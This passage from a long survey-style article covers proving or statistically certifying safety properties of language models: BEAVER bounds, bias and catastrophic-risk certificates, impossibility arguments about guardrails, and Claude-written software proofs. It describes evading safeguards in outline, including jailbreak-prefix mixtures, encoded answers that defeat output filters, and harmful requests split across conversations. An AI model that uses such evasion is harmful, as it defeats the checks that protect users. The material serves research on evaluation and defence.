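If answers have at most L tokens, BEAVER needs fewer than L/ε forward passes to reach tolerance ε. Partial answers of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε at each of the L lengths. For 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, the limit is 32,000 passes. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no verifier that grows the tree one expansion at a time can reach the same tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER.

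However, the tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved answer, not their total probability. In the toy example, ε was 0.08, but many small unresolved probabilities added up to a final gap of 0.33.

Long answers make this much worse. Suppose no token has a probability above 90%. Then any particular text of 66 tokens has a probability below 0.001, so with ε = 0.001 BEAVER would never reach a finished answer of that length. If all answers were at least that long, the lower bound would stay at 0. At 200 tokens, even the most likely text would have a probability of at most about 7 × 10^-10, and ε would have to be smaller still. For a fixed ε, the L/ε limit grows only in proportion to length, but a useful ε can shrink exponentially with length.

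This problem affects reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 50 chains at random for each prompt and bounded only the short answer that followed each one. Each bound is certain for its own chain, but conclusions about all possible chains are only statistical. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, seven of ten toxicity prompts were provably risky after some chains and provably safe after others.

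### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested three tasks with 300 prompts each:

- **Privacy:** the answer must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the energy company's emails. Answers have at most 16 tokens.
- **Secure code:** the continuation of a C or C++ file must not match any of 64 patterns for insecure code. Answers have at most 32 tokens.
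- **Toxicity:** the answer must pass the Detoxify rule. Answers again have at most 32 tokens.

Every prompt included instructions that pushed the model to break the rule, so the results describe its behaviour under that pressure rather than in ordinary use. A prompt counts as risky if the upper bound on the probability of obeying the rule is below 0.9, safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9, and open otherwise. A "safe" prompt may still produce a violation up to one time in ten, which would be far too often if the violation caused serious harm.

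| Model | Risky: privacy | Risky: secure code | Risky: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 103 | 54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 | 117 | 281 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 | 120 | 262 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 | 97 | 93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 | 155 | 279 |

Model size was not an obstacle for BEAVER. On the privacy task, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model needed about 15 forward passes per prompt, and the smallest Qwen model needed about 16. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds was at most 0.043 on every model, because email addresses are short and the models put most of their probability on a few of them.

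The gaps were much wider on the other two tasks. These are the results for Qwen3-4B at different tolerances:

| Task | ε | Forward passes per prompt | Average gap | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| Secure code | 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
| Secure code | 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |
| Toxicity | 0.01 | 82 | 0.268 | 118 |
| Toxicity | 0.001 | 561 | 0.224 | 103 |
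| Toxicity | 0.0001 | 4,068 | 0.178 | 95 |

Each tenfold reduction in ε took five to seven times as many passes, and about a third of the prompts were still unresolved at the end. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a tiny probability, so even a model that nearly always refuses may be hard to certify as safe.

The computation is practical at these lengths. A run of 300 prompts took an average of about 2 minutes for privacy, 24 for secure code and 21 for toxicity across the five models, on one high-end GPU (two for Llama). For toxicity, running the Detoxify classifier took 73% of the time.

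A certificate also applies only to the token-sampling settings for which it was computed. The figures above use the model's raw probabilities, while deployed systems often favour likely tokens and drop unlikely ones. With one such setting, the number of open secure-code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and nearly all the newly resolved prompts were safe. Even with identical settings, two runs put three to six of the 300 prompts in different categories because the probabilities varied slightly.

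### Is it better than sampling?

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws complete answers at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Those bounds are also certain, but repeated answers don't tighten them. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, though sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes. On toxicity with Qwen3-30B-A3B, BEAVER found 93 risky prompts in about 175,000 passes, while sampling found four in about 740,000. On secure code, BEAVER found 97 risky prompts and sampling found 95, but BEAVER certified 57 prompts as safe and sampling only 29.

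Sampling answers and counting the violations is a stronger alternative for a user who accepts a statistical guarantee. At ε = 0.0001, BEAVER uses 6,126 passes per secure-code prompt, which is enough to sample at least 191 answers of 32 tokens. A 95% confidence interval from 191 samples is at most about 0.15 wide, the same as BEAVER's average gap. At ε = 0.001, BEAVER uses 1,161 passes, which is enough for only 36 answers, and the interval could be about 0.34 wide, compared with BEAVER's 0.247. So BEAVER does better when the number of passes is small, and its bounds do not carry a 5% risk of error. But sampling is likely to give the narrower interval for longer answers or when more passes are available.

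Counting violations in a sample works badly when they are very rare, because the sample will usually contain none. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree, but only for harmful answers. They use the model's internal activity to guess which branches lead to harm. A bad guess wastes computation but cannot make the bound false, since every harmful answer the search finds has a known probability. For one dangerous request to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer is at least 4 × 10^-7. Sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer and gave an upper limit of 0.052.

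The true value could lie anywhere between those two numbers. Nazeri and colleagues' method can prove that a model can give a harmful answer, but it cannot show that a prompt is safe. In most of their tests, "harmful" meant only that the answer contained a word from a short list.

### Checking only the likely tokens

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, turn the tree into a Markov chain, the kind of model also built from TaxiNet's error rates. (This is Dennis Gross, not the Gross of *Compact Proofs*.) A model checker called Storm then evaluates queries written in PCTL, a logic for statements about probability and time. PCTL can express "eventually" and "always", so Storm can compute, for example, the probability that the text eventually uses more male terms than female ones.

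To keep the chain small, their tool keeps only the most likely tokens at each step. It adds tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold or it has a maximum number of them, and sends everything else to a dead-end state. In one test, Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" for five tokens, with a threshold of 80% and at most 15 tokens per step. The probability that the continuation leaned male was 0.0365, and the probability that it leaned female was 0.0030. The chain for the male query had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check.

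These numbers are exact for the truncated process, but they constrain the real model only loosely. If each step keeps exactly 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8^5, or 33%. The real probability of male-leaning text could then be from 0.04 to 0.71, and the comparison with female-leaning text could reverse. Gross and colleagues do not report how much probability they dropped. A result of zero means only that the event never occurs among the retained tokens.

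BEAVER also drops unlikely tokens to save memory, but adds their probability to the upper bound as if every dropped answer obeyed the rule. This keeps the interval valid and widens it by about 0.02 on average for secure code and toxicity.

### Enforcing the rule instead

If a rule is simple enough to check while the model writes, a developer can also enforce it. In constrained decoding, the software blocks any token after which the text could no longer satisfy the rule. Unlike BEAVER's bounds, this works for every prompt, and developers already use it to make models produce correctly formatted data. But blocking tokens changes the probabilities of the remaining answers.

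Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and then breaks the rule in 99% of cases. It starts with B the other 10% of the time and always obeys the rule. Among the answers that obey the rule, those starting with A should make up about 8%:

```
A and valid:   0.9 × 0.01  =  0.009
B and valid:   0.1 × 1     =  0.1
share of A:    0.009 / 0.109  ≈  8%
```

Software that blocks tokens one at a time still starts with A 90% of the time, because A alone doesn't break the rule. It then forces a continuation to which the model assigned a very low probability. The output follows the rule but may be poor in other ways.

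*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct adjustment, which is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that an answer continuing from it will obey the rule, then rescale the results to add up to 1. BEAVER bounds the same kind of chance for a whole prompt, but the software would need it for each candidate token at every step. The software can sometimes calculate this chance exactly for simple rules about form, but exact calculation is intractable for properties such as politeness, which only a classifier can judge. Ahmed and colleagues estimate it from simulated continuations and report that the resulting text has the desired property with over 95% probability, a success rate they measured but did not prove.

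### From one prompt to many

BEAVER's main limit is that each certificate covers a single prompt, and small changes in wording can matter. Gross and colleagues found that replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" made male-leaning text significantly more likely than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock".

Wadhwa and colleagues extend their guarantee to a set of prompts by sampling. For each task, they expanded 32 to 50 basic requests into 4,096 to 10,000 prompts, drew 300 at random, and ran BEAVER on each. For Llama-3.3-70B on toxicity, 279 of the 300 were risky, so with 95% confidence, between 89.5% and 95.6% of the full set is risky.

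The upper end of such an interval bounds only the share of prompts that BEAVER can prove risky. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, the interval runs from 29% to 40%, but BEAVER left nearly half of the sampled prompts undecided. If all of those were risky, 82% of the sample would be risky. The lower end is a statistical guarantee, but only for prompts drawn from the same set. Nazeri and colleagues also name distributions of prompts as future work.

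Sampling is unnecessary for a short, fixed list of prompts. At the average speed reported, BEAVER could check all 10,000 privacy prompts on one model in a little over an hour, so it could suit a product that only ever sends a model a few thousand known prompts. But a chatbot's users can type anything, and BEAVER has to build a new tree for every prompt because it can't apply one prompt's bound to another.

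## Harmlessness: can the behaviour of a language model be formally specified?

BEAVER checked answers against a list of email addresses, a set of code patterns and the scores of a small classifier. Most people who want a safe chatbot have a much broader property in mind, which is that the model never gives anyone harmful help. Since a language model can produce any text with some small probability, a true theorem would have to limit the probability of harmful help instead of ruling it out:

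```
For every prompt x in X:    Pr[ Harmful(x, answer) ]  ≤  δ
```

Someone has to choose the set X and the tolerance δ, and define Harmful so that a computer can evaluate it. Defining Harmful is the hard part. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) observe in *Lumos* that the properties people want from language models often come from human ethics, which is "not inherently formal".

### Unchanged answers when words change

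Local robustness is one way to avoid defining harm. Applied to text, it requires only that the model treat a prompt the same way after some of its words are replaced with similar ones. If the model refuses a dangerous request, a proof would show that it also refuses the versions with synonyms. But a model that helps with every version also satisfies the property, because the property only requires consistency.

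La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that language researchers borrowed this notion from image classification and that it suits language badly. Suppose a model that classifies film reviews is robust around "the movie was good". The guarantee may cover "the film was nice" but not "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion. Substitution can also change the meaning. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "good" and "bad" often lie close together, and the property may then require the wrong label for "the movie was bad". The same problem can arise with harm, since "How do I stop a fire?" and "How do I start a fire?" differ by one word, but a model should not always treat them alike.

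La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose "semantic robustness" instead. A linguistic rule, such as negating a sentence, generates new texts from an original. An oracle, a judge assumed never to be wrong, gives the right answer for each text and rejects any that do not belong to the task. The model is robust to the rule if its average performance on the new texts is at most slightly below its usual performance. This covers more of what matters in language, but it allows individual failures because the condition applies only to the average. People can act as the oracle for film reviews, but an oracle for harm would itself be the missing definition of harm.

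Even a narrow property takes a lot of computation to certify. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies that a detector still recognises harmful prompts after an attacker changes some tokens or appends a suffix. The experiments used a million random samples for each of 50 prompts, and the full set took about two weeks on eight high-end GPUs.

### A classifier as the definition of harm

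A developer can also define "harmful" as whatever a trained classifier flags, as Wadhwa and colleagues did for toxicity. This definition is exact and a program can evaluate it. It is also easy to satisfy, because software can run the classifier on every answer and replace any flagged answer with a refusal. The user then never sees a flagged answer, whatever the prompt and however large the model. The theorem is true and needs no verifier, but it leaves open how often the classifier is wrong:

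```
Pr[harmful]  ≤  Pr[flagged]  +  Pr[harmful but not flagged]
```

A verifier can bound the first term on the right, but estimating the second requires comparing the classifier with human judgement. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for a gender-bias detector in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* and found that it matched people's perceptions in 76% of cases. Suppose a certificate shows that the detector flags at most 7% of a model's answers. If the detector disagreed with people on 24% of all the model's answers, and every disagreement were a missed case, the true rate could be as high as 31%.

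*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) proves an upper bound on a judge's error. The method fine-tunes a judge, compresses the resulting changes, and calculates the bound from the judge's error on its training examples and the length of the compressed file. A shorter file gives a tighter bound, and the method needs no separate test examples. A bound of this kind limits only the average error on inputs that resemble the training examples, so it does not cover answers that an attacker selects because the judge misclassifies them. Training a model to satisfy the judge can cause the same problem without an attacker, since the model may learn to produce harmful answers that the judge misses.

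### A failure rate over chosen prompts

Another approach samples prompts from a chosen distribution and bounds the model's failure rate on that distribution with a stated confidence, instead of proving a claim about every prompt. BEAVER's extension to sets of prompts works the same way. A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has developed such certificates since 2024, at first under the name QuaCer (quantitative certification).

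*Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* bounds how often a model answers questions correctly. A later version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), generates its prompts from a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. A program picks a random part of the graph, turns it into a question, and adds distracting text and synonyms. The graph supplies the right answer, so nobody has to judge the model's answers.

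Bias is closer to harm. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models*, introduced a certificate for it, which they later renamed LLMCert-B. It works as follows:

1. Take two prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race, such as requests to complete a sentence about a man or a woman in some profession.
2. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of both prompts.
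3. Run the model on both, and let a bias detector compare the answers.
4. Repeat this 50 times and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased pair of answers.

The prefix may be a string of random tokens, a known jailbreak with noise added to its vectors, or a mixture. The mixture inserts instructions from several jailbreaks into the most effective one and changes a few tokens at random. The table shows results for gender, averaged over 250 pairs of prompts.

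| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, best-known jailbreak | Certified range, mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 41.0% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, filters off | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |

These models are old, but the comparison is still useful. GPT-4 passed both fixed tests almost perfectly but did noticeably worse on variations of the jailbreak, which a benchmark with a single jailbreak would have missed. Some models scored well because they refused to answer, which counts as unbiased.

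A certificate based on 50 samples cannot rule out rare failures. If all 50 pairs are unbiased, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/50), or 93%. Certifying 99% would take about 370 samples without a failure, and certifying a failure rate below one in a million would take about 3.7 million. Each certificate took one to two minutes, so at the same speed the one-in-a-million certificate would take 50 to 100 days for a single pair of prompts.

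In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (2025), Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues apply the method to conversations about subjects such as chemical weapons and cybercrime. They connect questions with similar meanings in a graph and draw random sequences of questions from it. In one version, the simulated user moves towards the harmful goal when the model answers and backs away when it refuses. A second model judges whether any answer reveals the harmful information. The certified lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic answer reached 70% for the worst model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier did best, while Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 did worst.

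A distribution over prompts can cover more conversations than a fixed benchmark. Wang and colleagues point out that 20 test conversations of five questions each can reveal at most 20 failures, while recombining their 100 questions gives up to 10 billion sequences. *Lumos* provides a programming language for writing such distributions. Using it with BEAVER, Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address under their adversarial prompts.

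But the researcher chooses the distribution, and real users may behave differently. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how badly a threshold can transfer, although it concerns wrong answers, not harmful ones. The experiment used one collection of questions, ARC, to set confidence thresholds meant to keep the error rate at or below 20%. On another, TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded that limit before recalibration, one of them by 30.6 percentage points.

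Counting failures also gives them all equal weight. A model that is rude in 1% of conversations has the same failure rate as one that gives working weapon instructions in 1%. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) acknowledge in *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* that their frequency-based certificates do not guarantee safety when severity matters.

### Written behaviour policies

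Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These come much closer to what people mean by harmlessness than a classifier's threshold does, but applying them requires judgement.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, holds that there is no universal definition of good and bad behaviour for language models, so each organisation that runs one has to set its own policy. He gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks". The user might want history, academic cryptography or instructions for an attack. A policy can allow the history and forbid the instructions, but the wording does not show which the user wants.

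A developer could use a second model to check each answer against the document. That again makes a classifier the definition of harm, so a proof would show only that the classifier accepts the answers. A panel of experts would probably judge better, but it could review only thousands of the possible answers. The experts would also sometimes disagree after reading the document carefully. A better classifier would not settle those cases, because the document does not determine the right answer.

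Some parts of a policy are more precise than others. For example, a rule that a model must never output a certain password needs no interpretation, and a verifier can check it. This suggests formalising the parts that are precise enough and using other methods for the rest.

### The case for partial specifications

Software engineers have long relied on specifications that cover only part of what they want from a program. A memory-safe program never reads or writes outside the memory it has permission to use, so attackers cannot take control of it by overrunning a block of memory. A memory-safe payroll program may still calculate salaries wrongly. Non-interference, another standard property, protects secrets by requiring that changing a program's secret inputs never changes its public outputs. It can be stated without specifying what the program is for.

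Both properties are useful because a violation is nearly always bad and because engineers can define them in terms of the program's own operations. There are similar properties for language models. The bias certificates have the same structure as non-interference because they change one attribute and check whether the outputs differ in a way they should not. In 2018, Sanjit Seshia and colleagues surveyed kinds of specification for neural networks, including robustness, fairness and requirements on the whole system that contains the network. LLMCert-B follows their idea of a local specification, which covers only a limited part of the input space.

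*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a certificate for models with a narrow job, such as customer support. It bounds the probability that the model produces text outside its intended subject, even when the prompt is adversarial. A bot that only discusses parcel deliveries is unlikely to explain how to make a poison, so the developer gets some protection against harm without having to define harm. The bot may still give a customer bad advice about a parcel. The method also offers little for a general assistant, which is meant to discuss almost any subject.

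### Harm from harmless pieces

Sceptics object that whether an answer is harmful depends on how it is used. The same explanation of how a toxin works may help a doctor or a poisoner. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, add that a user can request the parts of something harmful in separate conversations and combine them later. Their example is malicious software whose individual functions are ordinary code.

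The problem would remain even with a perfect definition of a harmful answer, because the formula at the start of this section evaluates one prompt and one answer at a time. A model can satisfy the specification with answers that are each harmless, and a user can still combine them into something dangerous. A stricter specification could forbid those answers too, but many people need the information for legitimate work. This objection is weaker when the information is freely available elsewhere, because the model then contributes little to the harm.

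A conversation can also become unsafe even if no single exchange breaks the rules. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes such cases and proposes scoring the whole session. Guarantees about single turns also weaken as a conversation gets longer. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 99%, whatever came before it, the guarantee for 50 turns is 0.99^50, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by using the tendency of conversations to stay within clusters of related states.

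Glukhov and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for filters that examine a model's output. They assume that the model can follow instructions to encode its answer and that the user may know any code. For any text the filter permits and any text it forbids, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one, so the permitted text might be an encoded forbidden answer. A filter that must also block encoded answers therefore has to permit everything or nothing.

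The proof is valid under its assumptions, but allowing "any code" is a very generous assumption. A code that turns a bread recipe into instructions for a weapon may already have to contain most of those instructions, so the user would learn very little from the model. Simple codes, such as shifting each letter by three places, are a more practical threat. A developer can restrict the output to pre-approved texts, which Glukhov and colleagues agree would prevent unexpected answers, but this makes the model much less useful.

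### Vassilev's proof

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the AI disregard them. NIST (2026) said the proof extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems and supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

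Vassilev first assumes that prompts can have any length. The set of unacceptable prompts is then infinite, because an attacker can always make a bad prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence. He models the guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument follows a 1974 version of Gödel's result by Gregory Chaitin and concerns statements of this form:

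```
T(x):  no program of n bits or fewer outputs the prompt x
```

There are only finitely many programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. T(x) must therefore be true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts. Now let n be 1,000,000 and consider this program:

```
for i = 1, 2, 3, …
    for every unacceptable prompt x of length at most i
        for every proof p of length at most i
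            if the checker accepts p as a proof of T(x):
                output x and stop
```

The program is short, with about 20 bits for the number n and perhaps 10,000 for the rest. If it ever stopped, it would have output a prompt x for which T(x) is true. But T(x) would then be false, because a program of about 10,020 bits would have output x. So the program never stops, which means the checker accepts no proof of T(x) for any unacceptable prompt x, although T(x) is true for infinitely many of them.

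Chaitin's argument is sound, but it does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statements are about how long a program must be to output a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without this information. For example, a guardrail that refuses every prompt cannot be evaded, yet the theorem still applies to its checker. The search program also has to go through the unacceptable prompts one by one, so it needs a way to recognise them, which a guardrail could use to block them.

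Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. In the first case, programs of at most n bits can output every unacceptable prompt. T(x) is then false for every such prompt x, and he counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker does not accept T(x). But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify. The second case repeats the earlier argument and has the same gap. He also stresses that a policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts. But one rule can cover an enormous number of prompts, as erase-and-check does.

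Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the theorem. According to Help Net Security, he recommends that organisations search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The best support for this advice is the record of successful attacks, including a public competition he cites in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. He also notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works.

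### Rice's theorem and a finite model

Rice's theorem is a more established impossibility result. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is whether a program ever prints a forbidden text.

To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program prints the forbidden text. Take any program P and build a new program Q that runs P without printing its output and, if P stops, prints the forbidden text. Q prints the text exactly when P stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

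The theorem covers all programs, with unlimited memory and running time, whereas a trained language model is a single fixed function. If the lengths of its input and answer are limited, exhaustive search could in principle settle the question, as it could for the finite encoders that Sälzer and colleagues studied. Glukhov and colleagues, who apply Rice's theorem to filters that judge programs, concede that it "does not technically apply" when inputs, outputs and memory are bounded. In practice, exhaustive search is infeasible because there are far too many prompts to try.

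*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) argues that the undecidability theorem can be avoided by using only AI systems that always halt. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) replies that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds in all finite systems. But it accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether the property holds in any particular finite system, which is all that a developer verifying one model would need.

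*Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues for proofs on the grounds that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated. This is correct in principle for an exactly specified property, but the shortest proof could be far too long for anyone to find or check.

Rice's theorem is more relevant to agents that write and run their own programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail algorithm that examines each program before it runs can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. The paper also proves that a finite list of banned programs always misses some dangerous ones, because there are infinitely many.

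Neither result rules out a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program and also blocks some harmless ones. Such a guardrail could, for instance, allow only programs from an approved list. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes the same limit from the user's side, where a guardrail that guarantees safety must reject some safe programs. A user may accept this if the approved programs are enough for the job.

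### Failures that exist and failures that matter

Many impossibility arguments are meant to show that at least one failure exists, which is almost obvious for a model that samples from its full range of tokens. Wang and colleagues assume that a catastrophic conversation can be found for any language model, so they measure how likely one is.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) expresses Dijkstra's point about testing in logical terms and applies it to exploits instead of bugs. Testing can reveal an exploit but cannot show that none exist. Some claims about all inputs can still have short proofs, as with Bollig's small network.

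Whether failures exist, how often they occur, and how hard they are to find are separate questions. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, most users will never see a failure, but a service that answers a billion prompts a day will produce about 1,000 failures a day. An attacker who gets feedback from each attempt may need only a few hundred tries to find a failure that ordinary users would almost never see.

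A failure can exist and still be harmless if it is too hard to find, as in cryptography. Every encrypted message has a key that opens it, and an attacker could in theory guess that key, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, so guessing is hopeless. Vassilev similarly aims to make finding a new exploit in an AI system take more resources than attackers have. None of the certificates described here bounds the resources needed to find an exploit, and a low failure rate on random prompts is only weak evidence about them.

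### What a useful specification would have to do

Advocates of formal specifications disagree about how much certainty to demand. Tegmark and Omohundro want mathematical proof, which they consider the only fully trustworthy source of information. Chaudhary and colleagues regard statistical certificates as the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed language models. They want specifications that policy makers and safety researchers can read without being engineers, and that developers can change quickly when new attacks appear. On this view, a narrow specification can be useful if it states which prompts it covers and if violating it is nearly always bad.

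Sceptics such as Glukhov and colleagues argue that a specification of harm would have to cover what a user can decode, remember and combine across conversations. No rule about a single answer can do this, so they propose treating misuse as a computer security problem, controlling access and monitoring what users do. Such a specification would describe accounts and permissions as well as text. Permissions are much easier to formalise than harm, but someone still has to decide which users to trust with which information.

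## Proofs for 123 software libraries: verifying software instead of the model

None of the methods so far can prove much about the general behaviour of a large language model, but a language model can write proofs about software. In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, working with the verification company Theorem, reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who contributed to this work, had earlier worked on the compact proofs about small transformers.

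The property proved is that a program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covers 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing is another name for randomised testing, which became Donaldson's main line of work. A fuzz test is a short program that passes generated inputs to a library and reports any that make it crash. The tests already existed, so somebody had already decided which functions to call and what counts as a failure. The team used them as follows:

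1. **Write the specification.** A fuzz test checks one input at a time. The specification requires the same good outcome for every input under 64 MB.
2. **Compile the program.** The proof is about the resulting machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
3. **Write the proof.** Claude writes it in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant.
4. **Check the proof.** Rocq accepts it only if every step is valid.

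If the program has a bug that breaks the property, no proof exists. In such cases, Claude patched the program and proved the property for the patched version.

A 64 MB file can take more than 10^150,000,000 forms. A finite proof can cover them all because the program handles them by repeating the same few instructions. Take a loop that adds up the bytes of an input:

```
i = 0
while i < size:
    total = total + data[i]
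    i = i + 1
```

The input has `size` bytes, numbered from 0, and the program must not read past the end. The proof shows that 0 ≤ i ≤ size every time the program reaches the second line. A statement like this, which holds on every pass, is called an invariant. It holds at the start, when i is 0. If it holds and the program enters the loop, then i is less than size, so `data[i]` exists, and adding 1 leaves i no larger than size. The invariant therefore holds whether the input has ten bytes or 64 million. The loop also ends, because size − i shrinks by 1 each time.

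Invariants for real machine code must also describe registers, memory and the operating system. The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point.

### What the proofs found and what they leave out

РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, reports hundreds of hidden bugs. In one bug, a counter could drop below zero and make a decompression program write outside its memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers usually use small inputs because they can run many more of them, so they could easily miss such a bug for years, whereas a proof has to cover large inputs too.

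The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. Most phones and laptops have other processors, so the theorem doesn't apply to the copies of these libraries they run, although the bug fixes do. An image decoder could also satisfy the property while returning the wrong picture, provided it didn't crash. The 239 entry points include only the successful proofs. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, and that it has invited outsiders to verify the results. Until they do, the figures are Anthropic's own claims about its product.

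### Why an untrusted model can write a trusted proof

Claude makes mistakes, and nobody could read 180 million lines to find them. Instead, Rocq's kernel checks the proofs. This small program applies a fixed set of logical rules and rejects any step that doesn't follow from them. Claude can therefore guess repeatedly, and a bad guess only wastes computing time. Donaldson calls the combination of language models and proof checkers "a marriage made in heaven" for this reason. But the theorem is about the library and gives no assurance about Claude, because it would be just as true if a dishonest model had written the proof.

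The kernel could itself have a bug. One defence is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Mathematicians did this in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and uses Lean, another proof assistant. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean declared "full confidence" in it a day later. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that it was also accepted by two independent checkers, each formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The same article quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who considers the proof very likely correct but says that no human understands it yet.

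A bigger risk is that a valid proof proves the wrong theorem. "The program never crashes on an input of negative size" is provable for any program, however faulty, because no such input exists. A model pushed to deliver proofs might well produce statements like this. For famous theorems, a program can check the statement against an accepted version. When Anthropic had Claude write a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the mathematicians' shared library for Lean. An XML parser has no agreed statement to compare with, so a person has to read the specification, which is at least far shorter than the proof.

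### How far the cost has fallen

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the cost of three landmark proofs written by hand, which make up the first three rows below.

| Proof | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a C compiler (2005) | 42,000 | 3 person-years |
| seL4, an operating-system kernel (2009) | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| Feit–Thompson theorem, in algebra (2012) | 150,000 | 6 years |
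| Fermat's Last Theorem, with Claude (2026) | 13 million | 11 days |
| Riemann hypothesis, with Claude (2026) | 17 million | about 6 weeks |
| 123 libraries, with Claude (2026) | 180 million | a few weeks |

Line counts are a poor measure of achievement because machine-written proofs are wordy, and Anthropic says the Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. How long the proofs took is more informative. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the company had expected the task to take several years. The proof still took about six billion tokens of output, and Claude was following Andrew Wiles's published proof.

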